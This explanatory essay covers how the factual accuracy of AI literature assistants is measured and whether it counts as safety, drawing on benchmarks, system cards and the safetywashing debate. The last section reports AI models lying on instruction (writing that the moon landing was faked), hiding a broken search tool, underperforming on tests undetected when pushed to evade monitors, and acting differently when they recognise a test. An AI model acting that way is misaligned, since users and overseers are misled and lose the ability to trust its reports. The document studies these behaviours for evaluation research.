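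Judges can also inherit errors from the evidence they receive. Rasheed and colleagues note that a reviewer agent often works from the same record as the writer, so it can confirm that a report is consistent but miss that it answers the wrong question. Their example comes from The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. One of its experiments was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. The experiment raised accuracy but used more computation, and the paper still presented this as improved efficiency. A reviewer that compared the text only with the reported accuracy would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer needs access to the original aim and sources, and should preferably run a separate search.

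### Training a model to satisfy its judge

Developers also use judges to choose which answers a model should learn from. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 245 of the 320 answers, and 35 of those were ungrounded. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise the grounded share from 79% to 86%, but the judge would score the set at 100%. A model trained on them would learn to write grounded text, but also the kinds of unsupported statement that this judge misses. This effect has been seen on a small scale. When Gao and colleagues selected answers by their automatic citation score, that score rose almost twice as much as the human ratings did.

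Keeping test questions secret only partly prevents developers from tailoring a model to the test. FACTS Grounding withholds half of its requests, and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, runs all the evaluations. But the models used as judges are publicly known, so a developer can use other documents to train a model to score well with them. A judge that wasn't used in training gives a fairer result, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the judges that were.

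The most direct test is for people to read a sample of the answers that the judge accepted, and the sample can be small. If 14% of the accepted answers are ungrounded, as they were here, someone who checks 20 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one ungrounded answer.

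## 2024 to 2026: literature accuracy as a safety measure

Better checking gives researchers fewer false statements, but people disagree about whether that makes an AI system safer or only more useful. A higher score on LitQA2 suggests that a scientist is less likely to act on a false answer, but also that the model is more able to supply expert biological knowledge to someone who means harm. Developers and researchers use the questions to assess both risks.

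### A high score as a warning

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a publicly downloadable 32-billion-parameter model for writing and analysing programs. Meta tested whether releasing the model could add to the risk of a catastrophe, and its tests of biological knowledge included LitQA2. Meta compared the model with three capable models that people could already download: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

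Each model answered the 199 public questions both without documents and with up to five calls to PaperQA2, which Meta had loaded with all the papers the questions came from. PaperQA2 raised the scores greatly, and LitQA2 was the only part of LAB-Bench on which any model scored at least as high as human experts. Code World Model did no better than similar models, with or without PaperQA2. Meta took this, along with similar results on its other tests, as evidence that the release would add little to the existing risk.

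The PaperQA2 result is weak evidence about the models themselves. The collection contained the right paper for every question, so the search was far easier than the one the human experts faced in 2024. Meta also warns that good tools can hide differences between models. Finding an obscure detail in an ordinary biology paper is very different from helping someone cause harm, and Meta used private tests for questions closer to that kind of help.

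The two uses also treat declined questions in opposite ways. In a reliability test, a declined question scores zero. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biological-risk tests, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, because its models refuse some questions they could answer and it wants an upper limit on how many they could get right. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and refuses the other 30. Its accuracy is 60% and its precision is 86%, but OpenAI's method would give it 90%. The post suggests that this adjustment, rather than new ability, explains the few large gains that GPT-6 Astra made on these tests.

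Laurent and colleagues built LABBench2 to measure whether models can do useful research, and they don't treat literature accuracy as a safeguard or a threat. They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports as evidence that models had nearly mastered parts of the older benchmark.

### Hallucination in official and company reports

Official bodies count hallucination as a risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it "confabulation" and lists it among twelve risks in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide. NIST warns that a model may also invent citations to justify an answer, which can make people trust the answer more, and advises developers to verify the sources in a system's output. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists hallucination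 as a reliability problem and groups such problems with bias and loss of human control as malfunctions.

Developers are less consistent. They publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the safety of the release, none of which is about hallucination. A later chapter describes one test, which uses ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

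This test is a poor guide to literature questions, because users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who never opens a cited paper won't report that it fails to support the claim. The test may also favour a new model, because it includes only conversations where an earlier model made a mistake. A new model that made as many mistakes, but on different questions, would look like an improvement. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of items.

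Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, puts factual errors in its chapter on alignment, which asks whether the model behaves as intended. The test, AA-Omniscience, covers 41 topics and allows no search. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, with nothing for declining, which is the same as a penalty of 1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. If that is a share of all questions, it is compatible with quite different behaviour:

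| Declined per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 78.5% |
| 20 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 85.6% |
| 43 | 57 | 0 | 100% |

Anthropic therefore also charts right, wrong and declined answers separately. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was nearly the same.

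The same card puts DRACO, the Perplexity benchmark that scores research reports partly on their citations, in its chapter on capabilities. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) likewise lists factuality scores beside reasoning and coding scores, and it mentions hallucination as a general limitation of such models. A wrong fact from memory can therefore count as an alignment problem at one company and a performance problem at another, and even the first company can treat a badly supported citation as a performance problem.

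### Why some errors matter for safety

A false claim in a literature summary is harder to notice than a program crash, because users usually have to open the cited paper to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Mistakes that users miss can enter published reviews, as some invented references have, and might then affect medical guidelines.

Correct citations don't remove this risk, because a real paper that supports a claim may still be the wrong kind of evidence. LABBench2 has 150 questions about this. Laurent and colleagues took studies that experts had excluded from one of 100 systematic reviews and asked models why the experts had rejected each one as evidence for a particular medical question. A checklist may not cover the reason, so the model has to find the flaw that made the study unsuitable for that question.

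The case for treating literature accuracy as a safety measure gets stronger as people supervise models less. A researcher who asks one question can check the answer, but an agent that runs a whole project uses its early answers as premises for later steps. In the check of Kosmos described earlier, 82% of the literature statements were accurate. If a conclusion depends on five statements of that quality, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 37% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the figure rises to 77%. Some mistakes won't matter, and a failed experiment may expose others. But if nobody reads the intermediate steps, the agent can choose its next experiment based on a false premise.

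### Why others call it product quality

The opposing view is that any useful tool needs to be accurate, and people don't normally call a better search engine a safety advance. Most wrong answers to literature questions waste someone's time. A researcher can correct them, and the assistant isn't trying to prevent that. If every improvement in accuracy counts as safety, a company can report safety progress just by selling a better product, without reducing the risk of misuse or loss of control.

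Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned this complaint into a measurement. They asked whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable in general. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected models' scores on twelve capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation, and it served as each model's capability score.
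3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 100% for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and negative if more capable models do worse.

They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench (78.7%) and Chatbot Arena (62.1%), two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, were in the same range. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted the scores about equally well. A developer could therefore report progress in alignment on these two tests just by training a larger model.

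With 26 models, the true correlation behind a measured 62% could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80%, which includes values that Ren and colleagues would call low. Their models also ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and scores on almost any two tests correlate across such a wide range of sizes. The correlation may be weaker among models of similar strength.

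A high correlation also doesn't show that an error is harmless. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but their argument is about where safety researchers should put their effort. If wrong citations will disappear as models improve, those researchers can do more good elsewhere, even if the citations do real damage in the meantime. For someone deciding whether to rely on today's assistant, it makes no difference why the error rate fell.

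Researchers can measure whether the objection applies to literature tests, but none of the literature studies described so far reports such a correlation. The FACTS Grounding results suggest the correlation would be well short of perfect, at least among strong models. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual knowledge and with web search, but it kept to a supplied document less often.

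### Separating reliability from capability

Precision can rise just because a system knows more, which limits its use as a safety score. These three pairs use results given earlier, per 100 questions. Precision is calculated from the counts shown, so the LAB-Bench figures differ slightly from the averages in the earlier table. The last column gives the share of questions a system did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

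| Test | System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision | Missed questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | PaperQA | 37 | 11 | 52 | 77% | 17% |
| | PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 | 85% | 35% |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | GPT-4o | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50% | 54% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 51 | 35 | 14 | 59% | 71% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | 99% |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46% | 33% |

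Precision rose in every pair, but the number of wrong answers fell only in the last. PaperQA2 and GPT-5.4 answered many more questions correctly than the systems above them, so they were more useful and any one answer was more likely to be true. But they still gave about as many false answers per hundred questions. On this test, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini and gave about a third as many wrong answers, so greater capability can't explain the drop.

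Counting wrong answers per hundred questions is therefore a better response to the safetywashing objection than measuring precision, as long as the system is allowed to decline questions. If it must answer every question, the number of wrong answers is simply a hundred minus the number of right answers, so the count adds nothing to accuracy. Like precision, the count must be reported with the number of right answers. Six systems are too few to establish how wrong answers vary with capability across models.

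The last pair also shows how to reconcile the two readings of LitQA2. When a model replaces wrong answers with "I don't know", its accuracy stays the same, so it looks no more dangerous in a report like Meta's, but an honest user gets fewer false statements. When it finds more right answers, both scores go up. A malicious user also benefits from knowing which answers to trust, and accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.

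A second way to separate safety from capability is to ask the same questions with and without the source papers, as Fischer and colleagues did. A tester could count a success only when the system answers correctly with the paper and declines without it. A system that always answers or always declines would then score zero. If a system answered 60 of 100 questions correctly with the papers and declined 54 of those 60 without them, it would score 54%. The 60 correct answers partly reflect capability. The share of those questions it declined without the papers, 90%, is closer to what a safety measure should capture.

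More capable models don't always do well at this. On the database questions, where the Librarian's papers rarely contained the answer, GPT-4o became more cautious, but the stronger GPT-5.4 still answered most of the time. This kind of test penalizes a model that correctly recalls the answer without the paper. The penalty is reasonable for a literature assistant, because its reader would have nothing to check the answer against, but it would be unfair to a model asked for general knowledge.

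Citations allow a third comparison, between systems that are about equally accurate. On computer science questions, OpenScholar-8B scored about as well for correctness as GPT-4o with retrieved passages, but its citations were much better. OpenScholar-8B is a far smaller model, so the difference must come from how its developers trained it and organized the search, not from general ability. A cleaner comparison would use only questions that both systems answered correctly and count how many of each system's answers had a supporting source. Even then, scoring that rewards citing every sentence could favor a system for its citation style rather than for better support.

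Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability. This would be easy to do for all three of these measures once enough models have been tested. A low correlation wouldn't be enough to validate a measure, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

### Errors, lies and deliberate failure

None of these measures shows why a model gave a false answer. The model may have misread a paper, guessed, or known the truth and written something else, and all three are scored the same. A perfect score also does not rule out an attempt to mislead. For example, an assistant could accurately describe and correctly cite five favourable trials of a drug but leave out the two that found harm.

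Testing whether a model lies requires some evidence of what it believes. MASK, a benchmark that both Meta and Anthropic use, first establishes a model's belief about a fact, then pressures the model to contradict it, for example through instructions from whoever set up the chatbot. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Both companies count declining to answer as honest in their figures.

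Meta found that adding instructions to reason through such conflicts raised Code World Model's honesty score, judged on final answers alone, from 44.8% to 56.8%. The model was unchanged, so the gain did not come from new knowledge. A model can also be more accurate but score lower on honesty. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers from memory than Mythos 5, and in Anthropic's simulated conversations it misrepresented files and search results less often than earlier models. Yet its MASK score was lower than those of other recent Claude models. When the instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, after noting in its reasoning that this was false and judging the request "low-harm".

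One of OpenAI's deception tests resembles a literature assistant's work. The model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is broken, and the test records whether the final message discloses this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out the failure deprives the user of a reason to distrust the answer, whatever caused the omission. But even this test can't distinguish neglect from deliberate concealment, so it measures misleading behaviour and not intent.

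Deliberate failure is a particular problem in biological-risk tests, where it would make a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could underperform in tests without being detected, but did not report the model doing so unprompted. Nothing suggests that Code World Model underperformed on purpose on LitQA2 either, but its score could not have shown whether it did.

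Models may also act differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, an automatic judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those conversations were not literature questions, and a model has less obvious reason to change its answer about a protein than its answer to a request for help with fraud. Testers could check for such an effect by asking the same literature questions in an ordinary user's words and in the format of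 a known benchmark, then comparing how often the model declines to answer.
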